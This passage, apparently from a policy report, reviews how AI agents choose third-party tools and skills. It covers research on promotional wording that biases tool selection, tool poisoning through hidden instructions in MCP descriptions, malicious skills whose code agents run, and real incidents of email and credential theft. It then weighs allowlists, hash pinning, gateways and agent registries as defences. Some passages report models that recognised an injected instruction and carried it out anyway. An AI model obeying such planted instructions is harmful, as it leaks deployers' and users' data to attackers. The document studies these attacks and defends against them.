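An agent reads little about a new tool beyond the seller's description, although some catalogues add a rating or an installation count. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined the code of twelve frameworks, mostly software kits for building agents. They found that none deliberately checks tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

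A seller's description of a tool therefore both advertises it and becomes part of the text that the model works from. A human buyer gets the seller's brochure separately from the employer's instructions, whereas a language model gets them together. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of language models, and sellers can exploit it.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took questions from a public benchmark that each needed one tool, and added a second tool that differed only in its description. The new description had one extra sentence, which called the tool the most effective for the purpose and recommended using it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B,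 showed a similar ratio. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one. GPT-4.1 also used a tool described as actively maintained about four times as often as an otherwise identical one, and none of these claims had to be true.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, ran a similar test on two newer but small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Praise with no checkable content raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped no more than a single superlative. The nano model picked a tool that could not do the job, because its numerical limit was too small, in 51% of trials with praise and 16% without.

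Some results were better. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, and praising a tool that requested unnecessary data made them at most three points more likely to choose it. But in that last test, the request specified that the task needed no personal data, and few real requests are so explicit. In a separate exploratory comparison of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least swayed by sales copy and the only one noticeably affected by a warning about commercial partners.

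Agents choose better when a listing contains usable facts. Putting numerical limits in separate fields, without sales text, raised the nano model's correct choices from 49% to 88%. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports a comparable gain from stating how much access each tool has. Without that information, Qwen3.5-397B chose tools with more access than necessary in 38.4% of scenarios, and adding it cut that rate by 19.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake in only 1.5% of scenarios, and its rate did not measurably change. However, these remedies require somebody to fill in the fields honestly, and a seller who wants the agent's data has a strong incentive to fill them in falsely.

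### Instructions hidden in a listing

A seller can also hide instructions to the agent in a tool's description, which researchers call tool poisoning. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. For example, the agent may follow a hidden instruction to change the recipient of an email that it sends with an ordinary mail tool. An agent is therefore exposed to the attack as soon as it reads a listing to judge it.

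Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built 1,348 test cases around 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The highest success rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but it explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model overlooked the attacker's instruction, not because it recognised a threat. More capable models often did worse because the attack relied on their skill at following instructions. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate against the smallest Qwen3 model from 14.0% to 41.8%.

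Some newer models are far more resistant. In November 2026 Shaikh and Montaruli published tests of 18 models in twelve frameworks with 45 attack scenarios. They let the tools run and set up their own server to check whether stolen data arrived. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, and in about an eighth of those successes a secret reached the server. Amazon's Nova Pro failed in 49.7% of tests, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5% and Claude Fable 5 in 0.4%. Opus 4.8 also refused 223 times while explicitly citing the poisoned description, so it often recognised the attack. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as an attack and then carried out the instruction anyway.

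The two teams used different attacks and counted success differently, so these figures and the 2025 results cannot be read as a trend. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that more capable models are more vulnerable. The test included no Gemini model, and its newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.5, so it does not establish that every leading developer has caught up. The researchers also fixed their attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a description until it works on the target model.

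Most frameworks give a deployer little extra protection. Success rates in nine of the twelve were between 23% and 26%, and the few that did better did so through unintended effects of their design. Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

An agent that is better at spotting misleading descriptions is no safer from attacks that don't depend on wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares attacks through tools that web pages offer to an agent, using two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The average success rate of attacks was lower with the newer models, falling from 74% to 59% for one kind of misleading description and from 35% to 17% for another. Attacks on weaknesses in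 the protocol itself still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

### Harmful skills

Agents can also acquire skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with small programs attached. A skill usually runs on the deployer's machine with the user's permissions, so it can do more damage than a remote tool that receives only the data in a call. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), the malicious part of a skill can be in its description, instructions or programs.

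Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested whether coding agents would copy harmful code from the examples in a skill's documentation. They wrote 81 harmful skills, used a language model to expand the set to 1,070, and tried them in Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI with five models. Depending on the combination of agent and model, the agent wrote or ran the harmful code in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, and ran it in 2.3% to 27.1%. In the best-defended combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, openly worded harmful instructions never worked, but the disguised examples still ran in 2.3% of cases. Two combinations had technical errors in more than 60% of trials. These counted as failed attacks, so the true rates for those combinations may be higher.

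The software around the model mattered a great deal. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 2.4% of cases in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, which at the time relied on the model's own caution. Sonnet 4.6 went from 2.3% to 10.7% when moved to OpenHands, which does not quite support Qu and colleagues' conclusion that such software is nearly redundant for a strongly trained model. Shaikh and Montaruli found little difference between frameworks, but most of the frameworks they tested were development kits, while Claude Code reviews permissions before it acts.

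The models also tended to miss different attacks. In Claude Code, each of the three models tested wrote or ran the harmful code in 13% to 21% of cases, but only 1.6% of the skills got past all three. A deployer could therefore ask several unrelated models to examine a new skill before using it. That would catch more attacks than asking one model, unless attackers were already testing their skills against the same models.

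All these tests began after the harmful skill had reached the agent. The risk in practice also depends on how many harmful skills are in circulation.

### How much of the public supply is malicious?

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in 600 to one in eight. Liu, Chen and colleagues applied the strictest test in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). They scanned 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 that matched in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait, and manually reviewed the 762 that misbehaved. *MalSkills* (2026) describes using both automated analysis and manual review across seven registries. The higher figures come from ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. One is from *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) gives the number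 of skills it is based on. *ASTELD* (2026) collects counts that the security companies Koi Security and Bitdefender made around the time of a large attack in early 2026.

| Source of the count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills*, seven registries | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, mainly ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
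| Bitdefender, in *ASTELD*, ClawHub | over 10,700 | over 824 | about 8% |
| Koi Security, in *ASTELD*, ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |

The figures in the first three rows are probably too low, because the researchers reviewed only what their scanners had flagged. The ClawHub figures come from one marketplace under attack, so they are a poor guide to other marketplaces in quieter months. Much higher percentages also circulate. For example, an earlier study called 26.1% of skills potentially risky, but it could not distinguish malicious skills from carelessly programmed ones.

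Comparable figures for MCP servers are scarce. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which 40.55% required no authentication. Others could exploit this weakness, but it is not evidence that the operators mean harm.

Scanners disagree about which skills are malicious. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a comparison of three scanners in which more than 80% of the skills flagged as malicious were flagged by just one scanner, and all three agreed on only 0.69%. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security firm AIR built a harmless fake skill to test this kind of vetting. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents.

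### Incidents in public catalogues

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in public was postmark-mcp, a copy of an email company's official tool. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer uploaded it to npm, a catalogue of JavaScript packages, on 15 September 2025, and two days later released a version that secretly copied users' emails. The package had 1,643 downloads. Koi Security discovered the theft and contacted the developer, who deleted the package. OSV published a public warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* points out that the deletion did nothing for organisations that had already installed the package. The emails still arrived, so an agent saw only a working email tool, as Koi Security stresses.

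OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills published on ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, and another 386 by 2 February. Most posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency. Removing them one at a time worked badly. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake version of ClawHub's own software that disappeared from the marketplace on 3 February. A near-copy stayed up and was installed almost 100 times.

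ClawHub then added automated scanning, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills there between February and May. Another company had publicly exposed one of them in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. One of the five recommended banks and brokers through links that paid its author a commission, and the author could change the recommendations at any time. An agent that checked only for password theft might have found nothing wrong with it.

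The largest incident by installations occurred on skills.sh, a skill directory run by the software company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a group of skills that imitated those of a popular AI tool. The skills were harmless when they appeared in early July 2026, but on 11 July their author added instructions that led agents to run a program that steals passwords and keys. By 2 August the directory showed more than 1.7 million installations across the group. Repeated and linked installations inflate that number, and nobody knows how many people the attack affected. An agent that read only a skill's main file would have missed the harmful command, which was in a second document used during setup. The skills also ranked among the directory's most popular, so an agent that treated popularity as a sign of safety would have been more likely to trust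 them.

The skills stayed up for three weeks because they went unnoticed. Vercel and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. The same attacker had also put two harmful packages on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, where defenders found one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

People who install software by hand face similar attacks. In October 2026 a fake version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor and tried to open a hidden connection into users' computers (Arghire, 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*). It was available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers, according to press figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026).

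### The risk of choosing many times

Reid and colleagues point out that reliability over repeated trials often matters more than the ability to succeed once. If a fraction r of the services that an agent accepts is harmful, and its choices are independent, the probability that all n choices are harmless is (1 − r)^n. The chance of accepting at least one harmful service is therefore 1 − (1 − r)^n. With r at 1%, this chance is about 10% after ten choices and 63% after a hundred. With r at 0.16%, the lowest share in the table, it is 15% after a hundred choices and 80% after a thousand.

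The agent's judgement changes r. If an agent chooses at random from a catalogue in which 1.9% of the skills are harmful, r is 1.9%, and the agent has an 85% chance of accepting at least one harmful skill over a hundred choices. If it instead rejects nine in ten of the harmful skills and none of the good ones, r falls to about 0.19% and the chance to 18%. But harmful sellers can also advertise. If their wording makes the agent seven times as likely to choose each remaining harmful skill, r rises to 1.3% and the chance to 74%. The factor of seven comes from the test of GPT-4.1 and is probably too pessimistic, because honest sellers can use the same wording.

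In practice, an agent's choices are not independent. An agent that calls one service a hundred times has made only one choice, unless the service changes after the first call. Harmful skills also arrive in bursts. A single attacker made 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. If a catalogue has no harmful skills in nine months out of ten and 10% in the tenth, the average is still 1%, but an agent that makes all its hundred choices in one randomly selected month has only about a 10% chance of choosing any harmful skill, compared with 63% if the choices were independent. If it chooses in the bad month, it should expect about ten harmful skills.

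Agents from different deployers that run on the same model and search the same catalogue will also tend to favour the same listing and miss the same warning signs. One well-written harmful listing could therefore reach thousands of companies in a week, whereas independent mistakes would be spread across companies and months.

### A safe service can still be an unlawful choice

Even if an agent never misjudged a service, the Paris employer would still need signed clauses and a transfer assessment before sending a CV to the skills platform in Singapore, and the Ohio engineering firm would still need an export licence for its pump drawing.

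An agent that judges whether a service is safe performs only one of the six functions of approval, the assessment. Its judgement does not bind the service to any terms or show the applicant who has the data, and a log of the agent's reasons would not identify the operator.

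## How much do lists of approved services solve?

A list of approved services lets a deployer do the slow work before the task. Someone identifies the Singaporean skills platform, assesses it, signs the clauses and updates the privacy notice, and the agent can then call the platform in milliseconds. The agent may still choose among the services on the list, but it can't use one that nobody has assessed. A list therefore rules out run-time discovery rather than making it safe. Even this works only if services stay much the same after approval, and many change substantially.

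### Security rules for known parties

Computer security has long relied on such lists. A firewall has rules about which machines may connect to which addresses, and it usually blocks all other connections. An application allowlist does the same for programs. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) describes it as a list of authorised applications and components, which security software uses to decide what may run on a machine. NIST, the US standards institute, considers allowlisting stronger than blocking known bad programs, and suggests also checking that approved programs haven't been altered.

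DHS NCCIC's *Guidelines for Application Whitelisting in Industrial Control Systems* recommends allowlists particularly for static equipment, such as the database servers in a factory's control system. These machines run the same few programs for years, so the list rarely changes. An agent that looks for new tools would probably need frequent changes to its list.

OAuth also began with known parties. It is the standard behind many screens that ask a user to let one program into an account with another company. Suppose a recruiter wants an agent to read her online calendar. The calendar company's authorisation server shows her the name of the program requesting access. If she agrees, the server sends a code to the program's return address, and the program exchanges the code for an access token. The server needs the program's true name and return address, or an impostor could collect the code.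 OAuth did not specify how the server should get them. According to an IETF draft on the subject, the two sides historically settled this outside the protocol, typically when a developer registered the program with the service.

### When the program and the service have never met

Model Context Protocol (MCP) users often connect to a server by pasting its address into their client, and the client's developer may never have heard of that server. The protocol's maintainers concluded that nobody could register every client with every authorisation server.

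Their first answer was dynamic client registration, which *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* (Bradley, Machulak and Hunt, 2015) had already standardised. The program sends its name and return address to the service and receives an identifier. Model Context Protocol (2025) still recommended this method in June 2025, but it worked badly where any program could register. Each installation registered separately, so an administrator could find hundreds of records for one application. Anyone could also flood the registration address with requests.

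In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol switched its recommendation to client metadata documents, which Carleton and Parecki (2025) had proposed in July in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*. The program's identifier is now a web address on its developer's domain. A file at that address gives the program's name and its permitted return addresses. The service fetches the file, checks that the identifier inside matches the address, and accepts only the return addresses listed there. The protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) deprecates dynamic registration.

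The change made it harder to be sure who wrote a program. When developers registered by hand, a service's operator could ask who had written a program before letting it connect. A metadata document proves only that somebody controls a web domain, and anyone can buy a domain and enter "Claude Desktop" as the program's name. Programs on a user's own computer are harder to identify, because their return address is that same computer. A malicious program running there can present the genuine program's identifier, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves. The service must show the user where the authorization code will go. Demanding further proof and accepting only trusted domains are optional.

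These checks help a service decide whether to admit an agent, but they do little to help the deployer decide whether the service should receive the data. OAuth did not need to cover that second decision, because developers chose a service before registering with it. The deployer therefore needs its own list of approved services.

### Building a list for an agent

The AEPD recommends a catalogue that records each service's version, reliability and the contexts it suits. It should include internal services, such as a data store or a tool that can see an employee's screen. The catalogue can then serve as an allowlist, which also blocks calls to services the model has invented. The AEPD suggests adding narrower limits for each processing activity, so that a recruitment agent and a payroll agent can reach different tools and data. In its example, an agent that answers questions about regulations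 does not need web access if the organisation keeps an up-to-date collection of the texts.

The Paris employer's entry for the psychometric service might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Example | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The operator's legal name, country and server address | Refuses any other address |
| Version | A fingerprint of the approved tool's definition | Suspends the tool if the definition changes |
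| Purpose | Scoring work-style tests for recruitment | Refuses calls from the employer's other agents |
| Permitted data | Test answers under a random code | Refuses calls that contain a name or an email address |
| Parameter limits | Forty answers, each from 1 to 5, and no free text | Refuses any other format |
| Contract and transfer | The signed contract, the US framework listing and a review date | Refuses calls if any of these has lapsed |

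The gateway is a program between the agent and the outside world. When the agent makes a call, the gateway looks for an entry and refuses the call if there is none. Otherwise it runs the checks in the table, forwards the call if they all pass, and logs the result either way. Because the entry contains the operator's legal name, the log can later be used to tell an applicant who received the data.

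Checks against the list have to run outside the model. If the list exists only in the agent's instructions, a poisoned tool description may cause the model to ignore it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* makes the same point about limits on an agent's privileges in general. Running the checks outside the model adds little delay. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) built a gateway that hides suspended tools from the model, checks the arguments of each call and keeps a signed log, and it added about half a millisecond per call.

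A list like this can perform all six functions of approval, as long as people do the work behind each entry. It also helps the vendor under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent choosing from a documented catalogue stays within what the provider assessed.

For agents in open environments, Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as possibly hostile. One of their options is to restrict the agent to few tools, narrow goals, written procedures and fixed formats for anything it hands over. This suits a shop's customer-service agent, which may receive requests from customers' agents that nobody can identify, because those agents can make it do very little. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent is much less general. The option is also less useful for the Paris agent, whose job includes sending data to other companies.

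### Tools that change after approval

Kraishan (2026) collected the whole official MCP registry in August 2026 for *Same Name, Different Server*. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or addresses, and 40.6% had changed in meaning or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Most of that 40.6% had rewritten a description, which may be harmless, but 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, although neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A gateway would block such a move if it permits only the approved host, but not if it checks only the server's name.

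The registry does not store tool definitions, so Kraishan could not see how the tools themselves had changed. Ameur and colleagues installed and compared 604 releases of 39 servers. One server, Desktop Commander, has a tool that runs commands on a user's computer. At first the tool accepted only a command and a time limit. The next release also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A rule that permits only safe commands in one shell may be useless in another. Every old call still worked, so the new release would have passed a compatibility test.

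At least 76 of the 580 backward-compatible changes in the study added or widened an argument that determines what a tool acts on, where data go or how the tool runs. A few servers accounted for most of them, so the figure is a poor guide to servers in general. The study also examined eight clients, development kits and scanners. None of the six whose behaviour could be determined prompted for fresh approval when a tool's powers grew.

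The usual remedy is to pin each tool with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's definition. Changing even a comma produces a different hash. The gateway stores the hash at approval and recomputes it whenever it receives the definition. If the hashes differ, the gateway suspends the tool until somebody approves it again.

Pinning can create a lot of work. In Ameur and colleagues' 21-month sample, pinning full definitions would have led to 2,004 requests for re-approval, 1,895 of them from 15 popular third-party servers. One release can change dozens of tools, so a reviewer could handle many requests together. Of the total, 807 involved only a title or description, but a deployer that skipped those by pinning only the input schema would miss tool poisoning. One that pinned only the description would have missed the new choice of shell.

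Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval only when a tool may accept something it did not accept before. Their rule reduced the requests to 645, but it ignores changes to descriptions, so a deployer would need another check for those. They also worry that people will approve even 645 requests without reading them.

A hash of the definition does not show whether the software behind it has changed. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the servers' versions. If a server is a downloaded program, the deployer can also hash the program and its components and keep its own copy. A company that had kept the first version of postmark-mcp, for example, would not have received the later one that copied users' emails. But the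 operator of a remote server can replace its software at any time without changing anything the deployer can hash.

Chen and colleagues suggest recording a tool's responses to test requests when it is approved and comparing later responses with them. In an experiment with 16 tasks, in which tools had been swapped for altered ones, this cut corrupted tasks from 15 to 9. The method cannot detect a tool that returns the right answer and secretly keeps the data.

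### Other services behind an approved one

The gateway can check the call to an approved server but not the calls that server makes next. Under MCP's security rules, a server that uses another company's service must obtain a separate token for that service and may not pass on the one it received from the agent. This protects the deployer's credentials, but it also means the other company deals only with the approved server. If the server runs on the deployer's own machine, the deployer can confine it to named addresses, and the AEPD recommends such restricted environments. With a remote server, the deployer must rely on a contract that limits onward calls.

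A short list of approved services can still permit almost everything if it includes an unrestricted browser. Approving a file-hosting company also approves all of its customers, one of whom may be an attacker.

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. This was possible because the list of approved network addresses for Claude's code-running feature included Anthropic's own API. An entry for a shared service therefore needs to specify the account and the permitted operations as well as the address. A browser needs its own list of approved sites, which makes it much less useful as a general tool.

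### Old entries and unofficial agents

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, while three-quarters of those with enough observations never changed. A reviewer who could recheck only 5% of entries, and chose those that had changed most often, would catch only about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions later changed. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its hash changes and periodically checking the whole catalogue.

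A company with fifty entries can easily compare every hash automatically, but changes that don't affect the software are harder to track. A supplier can come under sanctioned ownership, let a security certificate expire or drop out of the EU-US framework while its tool stays the same. Entries therefore also need review dates, and the gateway should query official lists directly where it can.

A list also has no effect on agents that bypass the gateway. Blycha, Myint and colleagues believe that most organisations already contain unapproved agents, although they give no measurement (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). A recruiter who has to wait five weeks for a new service may paste a CV into a personal account instead. If the company blocks the service on its network, she can still use her own phone. The company then has no log and doesn't know who holds the data, so a very strict or slow list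 can leave it less informed than a more permissive one.

### What a list costs

Nobody appears to have measured how many tasks agents fail because a service is missing from a list. Going by Stein's figures, a list confined to official servers would exclude about 95% of the tools but keep about 58% of the downloads that Stein could trace. An official server will sometimes offer a substitute, so the loss of useful work is probably smaller than the remaining 42%. This is a rough guess, since downloads are only a loose proxy for tasks.

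The time needed to add an entry depends on what the agent will send. A reviewer may need a few minutes to check the operator and terms of a weather service that receives only a city's name. The skills platform in Singapore takes far more work to review, and a critical supplier to a bank takes even more.

Adding a service to the list takes about the same effort however often the agent then uses it. If an entry takes €500 of staff time, that comes to 5 cents a call over 10,000 calls, but €250 a call over two. Lists therefore work well for services that agents use constantly and badly for the unusual requests where finding a service during the task would help most.

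Lists of approved services give established suppliers an advantage. They have audit reports and standard contracts ready, and employees ask for them by name. A new supplier gets no calls until somebody approves it, but without users it has trouble getting a reviewer's attention. The effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for agents.

The safety benefit of preferring popular suppliers is uncertain too. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars, a common measure of popularity, and the number of security weaknesses a scanner flagged. In a model that held code size and age constant, the odds of a serious finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers also tend to have more code, which raises the odds.

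A deployer can recover some of the lost tasks by approving a kind of call instead of a company. A bank, for example, might allow lookups that reveal nothing about its customers. The gateway would have to inspect search terms and web addresses, since an agent can put a person's details in either. The deployer still wouldn't know who ran the sites, so this kind of approval suits ordinary lookups and little else.

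### Services with lists of their own

A service can refuse an agent even if the deployer has approved the service. Auth0, which sells login and access software, advises companies that run MCP servers in production to have an administrator import each client's metadata document by hand rather than let clients register themselves. MCP itself gives priority to existing relationships, since a client should use a registration it already has before it tries a metadata document.

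Some services object to agents that hide what they are. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' Amazon accounts while posing as an ordinary browser. Customers had asked it to shop for them, but Amazon argued that Amazon also had a right to decide whether to admit the agent.

Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents because, they say, today's protocols can show that an agent has technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. They are proposing their own registration system, so they have an interest in the answer. But a service that knows it is dealing with an agent has options besides refusing it. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026 and lets the shop and the banks on both sides of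 a payment see that an agent made the purchase. A bank could then set a lower spending limit for agents instead of blocking them.

Under EU payment law, a bank must give a licensed payment company access to a customer's payment account if the customer agrees, even if the bank has never dealt with the company and has no contract with it. The company presents a digital certificate containing its name, authorised role and regulator, which the bank's software can check almost instantly. An AI company without a licence cannot obtain this certificate, so the bank may turn its agent away even when the customer wants to use it.

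## Can a shared registry vouch for a stranger?

Deployers that keep their own lists repeat checks that others have already made on the same services. A shared registry could let them do this work once. An agent would look up an unfamiliar service and use it if somebody had admitted it to the registry. Payment cards and EU open banking already work roughly like this, but their members also accept rules about who pays when something goes wrong. Agent registries in late 2026 can usually show that a service controls a certain account, web domain or key. Few establish which company is behind the service, and none seems to compensate a deployer for a bad entry.

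### Central, company-run and distributed registries

The official MCP Registry is a central directory of servers for the whole protocol. As Singh and colleagues described it in 2025, a publisher signs in through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and uploads a short file describing its server. To use a name based on a web domain, such as com.microsoft, the publisher must also add a code to the domain's DNS records (the public records that tell computers where to find it), which only someone who controls the domain can do. The registry holds descriptions of servers, while other catalogues hold the programs themselves. Its checks determine who may use a name but don't include a review of the company.

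Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a directory that Microsoft runs for its business customers. When a customer builds an agent with Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry, the agent automatically appears in the customer's directory, where an administrator can see it and control its access. The directory does little for the Paris employer, because the skills platform in Singapore is in another customer's directory or in none. Singh and colleagues listed links between customers' directories as a planned feature.

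The NANDA Index, a project based at MIT, is a distributed registry. For each agent, it keeps a signed record of at most 120 bytes that points to a longer description stored elsewhere. That description consists of signed claims, which an outside body such as an auditor can sign. Different organisations can run parts of the index, and the project plans to host it at 15 universities. The directory of AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started, goes further and spreads its index over many machines. It names each record by a fingerprint of its contents, so an agent can fetch the record from any machine and detect whether it has been altered. Singh and colleagues favour distributed designs, but several of these researchers are building the two systems described here.

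The MCP Registry and Entra Agent ID are in use in late 2026, and companies can install AGNTCY's software. In August, Reid and colleagues described the NANDA registry as still under development. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a Chinese project with a public pilot that covers agents, skills, MCP servers and other tools. Most other schemes are prototypes or designs. A few directories already gain entries without human help. Agents in AI Village, a long-running experiment with agents from leading AI companies, registered themselves in two directories that other agents also use.

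### One verification, from registration to refusal

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete check and a prototype of it. The design copies the hierarchy of the internet's domain name system. A body called the Agent Root keeps a list of trusted registries, the registries admit agents, and "resolvers" answer searches. If the American psychometric firm joined and the Paris employer's agent then looked for a test, the process would run as follows.

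1. The firm's software creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and sends a registry the public key, which lets anyone check them. It also sends the firm's domain name, the agent's address and version, and a description of what the agent does.
2. The registry tests whether the firm controls the domain, again through the DNS records. If the test fails, it rejects the application.
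3. The registry adds its own suffix to the firm's domain, so that abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. The new name shows which registry admitted the agent.
4. The agent receives two certificates that tie its name to its key. One comes from a public certificate authority, as a website's does, and the other proves the agent's identity within its own trust domain.
5. The registry publishes the agent's description with fingerprints of the certificates. It also enters the registration in a transparency log, a record that nobody can change without leaving a trace.
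6. Later, the employer's agent asks a resolver for psychometric tests. The resolver searches its own copy of the entries, drops agents that have expired or lost their registration, and drops all agents from registries that the Root no longer trusts.
7. The employer's agent checks the certificates of the candidates it receives. For more sensitive work it can also check the log, and at the highest level it compares the certificate with a signed DNS record.
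8. If a required check fails, the agent refuses the candidate. Otherwise it opens an encrypted connection in which both sides prove that they hold their private keys.

Searches in the prototype took 25 milliseconds on average, and 99% took no more than 165 milliseconds, so the look-up would hardly delay an agent. Registration took 58 milliseconds on average, which is convenient for the psychometric firm but too short for anyone to read an audit report or telephone a customer. The registry tested the firm's control of a domain and processed the firm's description of itself. Zhang and colleagues also allow a registry to review an organisation's identity when an agent has no domain, which would presumably take much longer.

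Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested similar checks against attacks in a simulation. In their design, each organisation runs its own certificate authority and agrees to accept the others' certificates, so there is no shared root. Some attacks fail without any defence because the language model refuses to cooperate, so they compared results with and without each check. When the attacker used a certificate from outside this federation, checking only the caller's key stopped 56% of attempts, while checking the certificate stopped all of them. Refusing a partner organisation whose membership had ended raised the share of attacks stopped from 37% to 93%. Across all 14 kinds of attack, the full set of checks raised that share from 43% to 84% and added about 0.17 milliseconds to each request.

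The receiving organisation could also check which model, tools and instructions the caller was running. This stopped every attempt to swap the approved model for another, an attack that had always succeeded before. But these checks protect an organisation from agents that call it, and the Paris employer needs to know about a service it is about to call. The simulation also checked an agent's model and instructions only where the request first arrived, so the checks provide no information about agents further along the chain.

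### What an entry proves

A registry entry mixes facts that somebody tested with statements that the registry only passes on.

| Statement about the service | What supports it |
|---|---|
| It controls this domain | A test by the registry |
| It holds this private key | A test by the agent when it connects |
| Its entry is the one it registered | A signature or the transparency log |
| A certain company owns it | A check of official records, if the registry made one |
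| It can score work-style tests | The operator's word |
| Its servers are in Germany | The operator's word, if the entry mentions location at all |
| It deletes the answers after scoring | The operator's word, if the entry mentions data handling at all |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a properly registered agent may still misuse tools or produce unsafe results. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, complain that existing registries rely on sellers' own claims about capability. They propose a registry that would test these claims and record the results on a blockchain. Such tests could help an agent avoid incompetent services, but they could not show that a service does nothing else with the data. Reid and colleagues explain that one success proves an agent has a capability, but no set of tests can prove that it lacks one it has reason to hide. For example, a tester can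 confirm that the psychometric service scores forty answers correctly without discovering that it also keeps the answers.

A domain and a key also don't provide all the information the law requires. Checking whether a data transfer is legal requires the operator's legal name and country, and sanctions checks also require the names of its owners. A registry could collect these facts from company registers when it admits a member, and agents could then read them in milliseconds. But collecting them would not bind the member to any terms.

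### Why the rules matter more than the directory

Reid and colleagues' three tiers of deployment also differ in their basis for trust. Where one organisation governs every agent, it knows where each came from. In a federation, organisations trust one another because they have accepted a common framework. In an open environment, an agent must verify what it can about a counterparty and otherwise distrust it.

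A federated framework combines an agreement among its members with shared technology. The agreement sets members' obligations, how they may configure their agents, who is liable and how they resolve disputes. The technology includes message formats, identity checks, monitoring and the directory of agents. If twenty hospitals sign an agreement and list their agents in a directory, any stranger an agent finds there has known duties. The same software could run as a public website that anyone may join. Agents could search it just as well, but the strangers they found would not have agreed to any duties.

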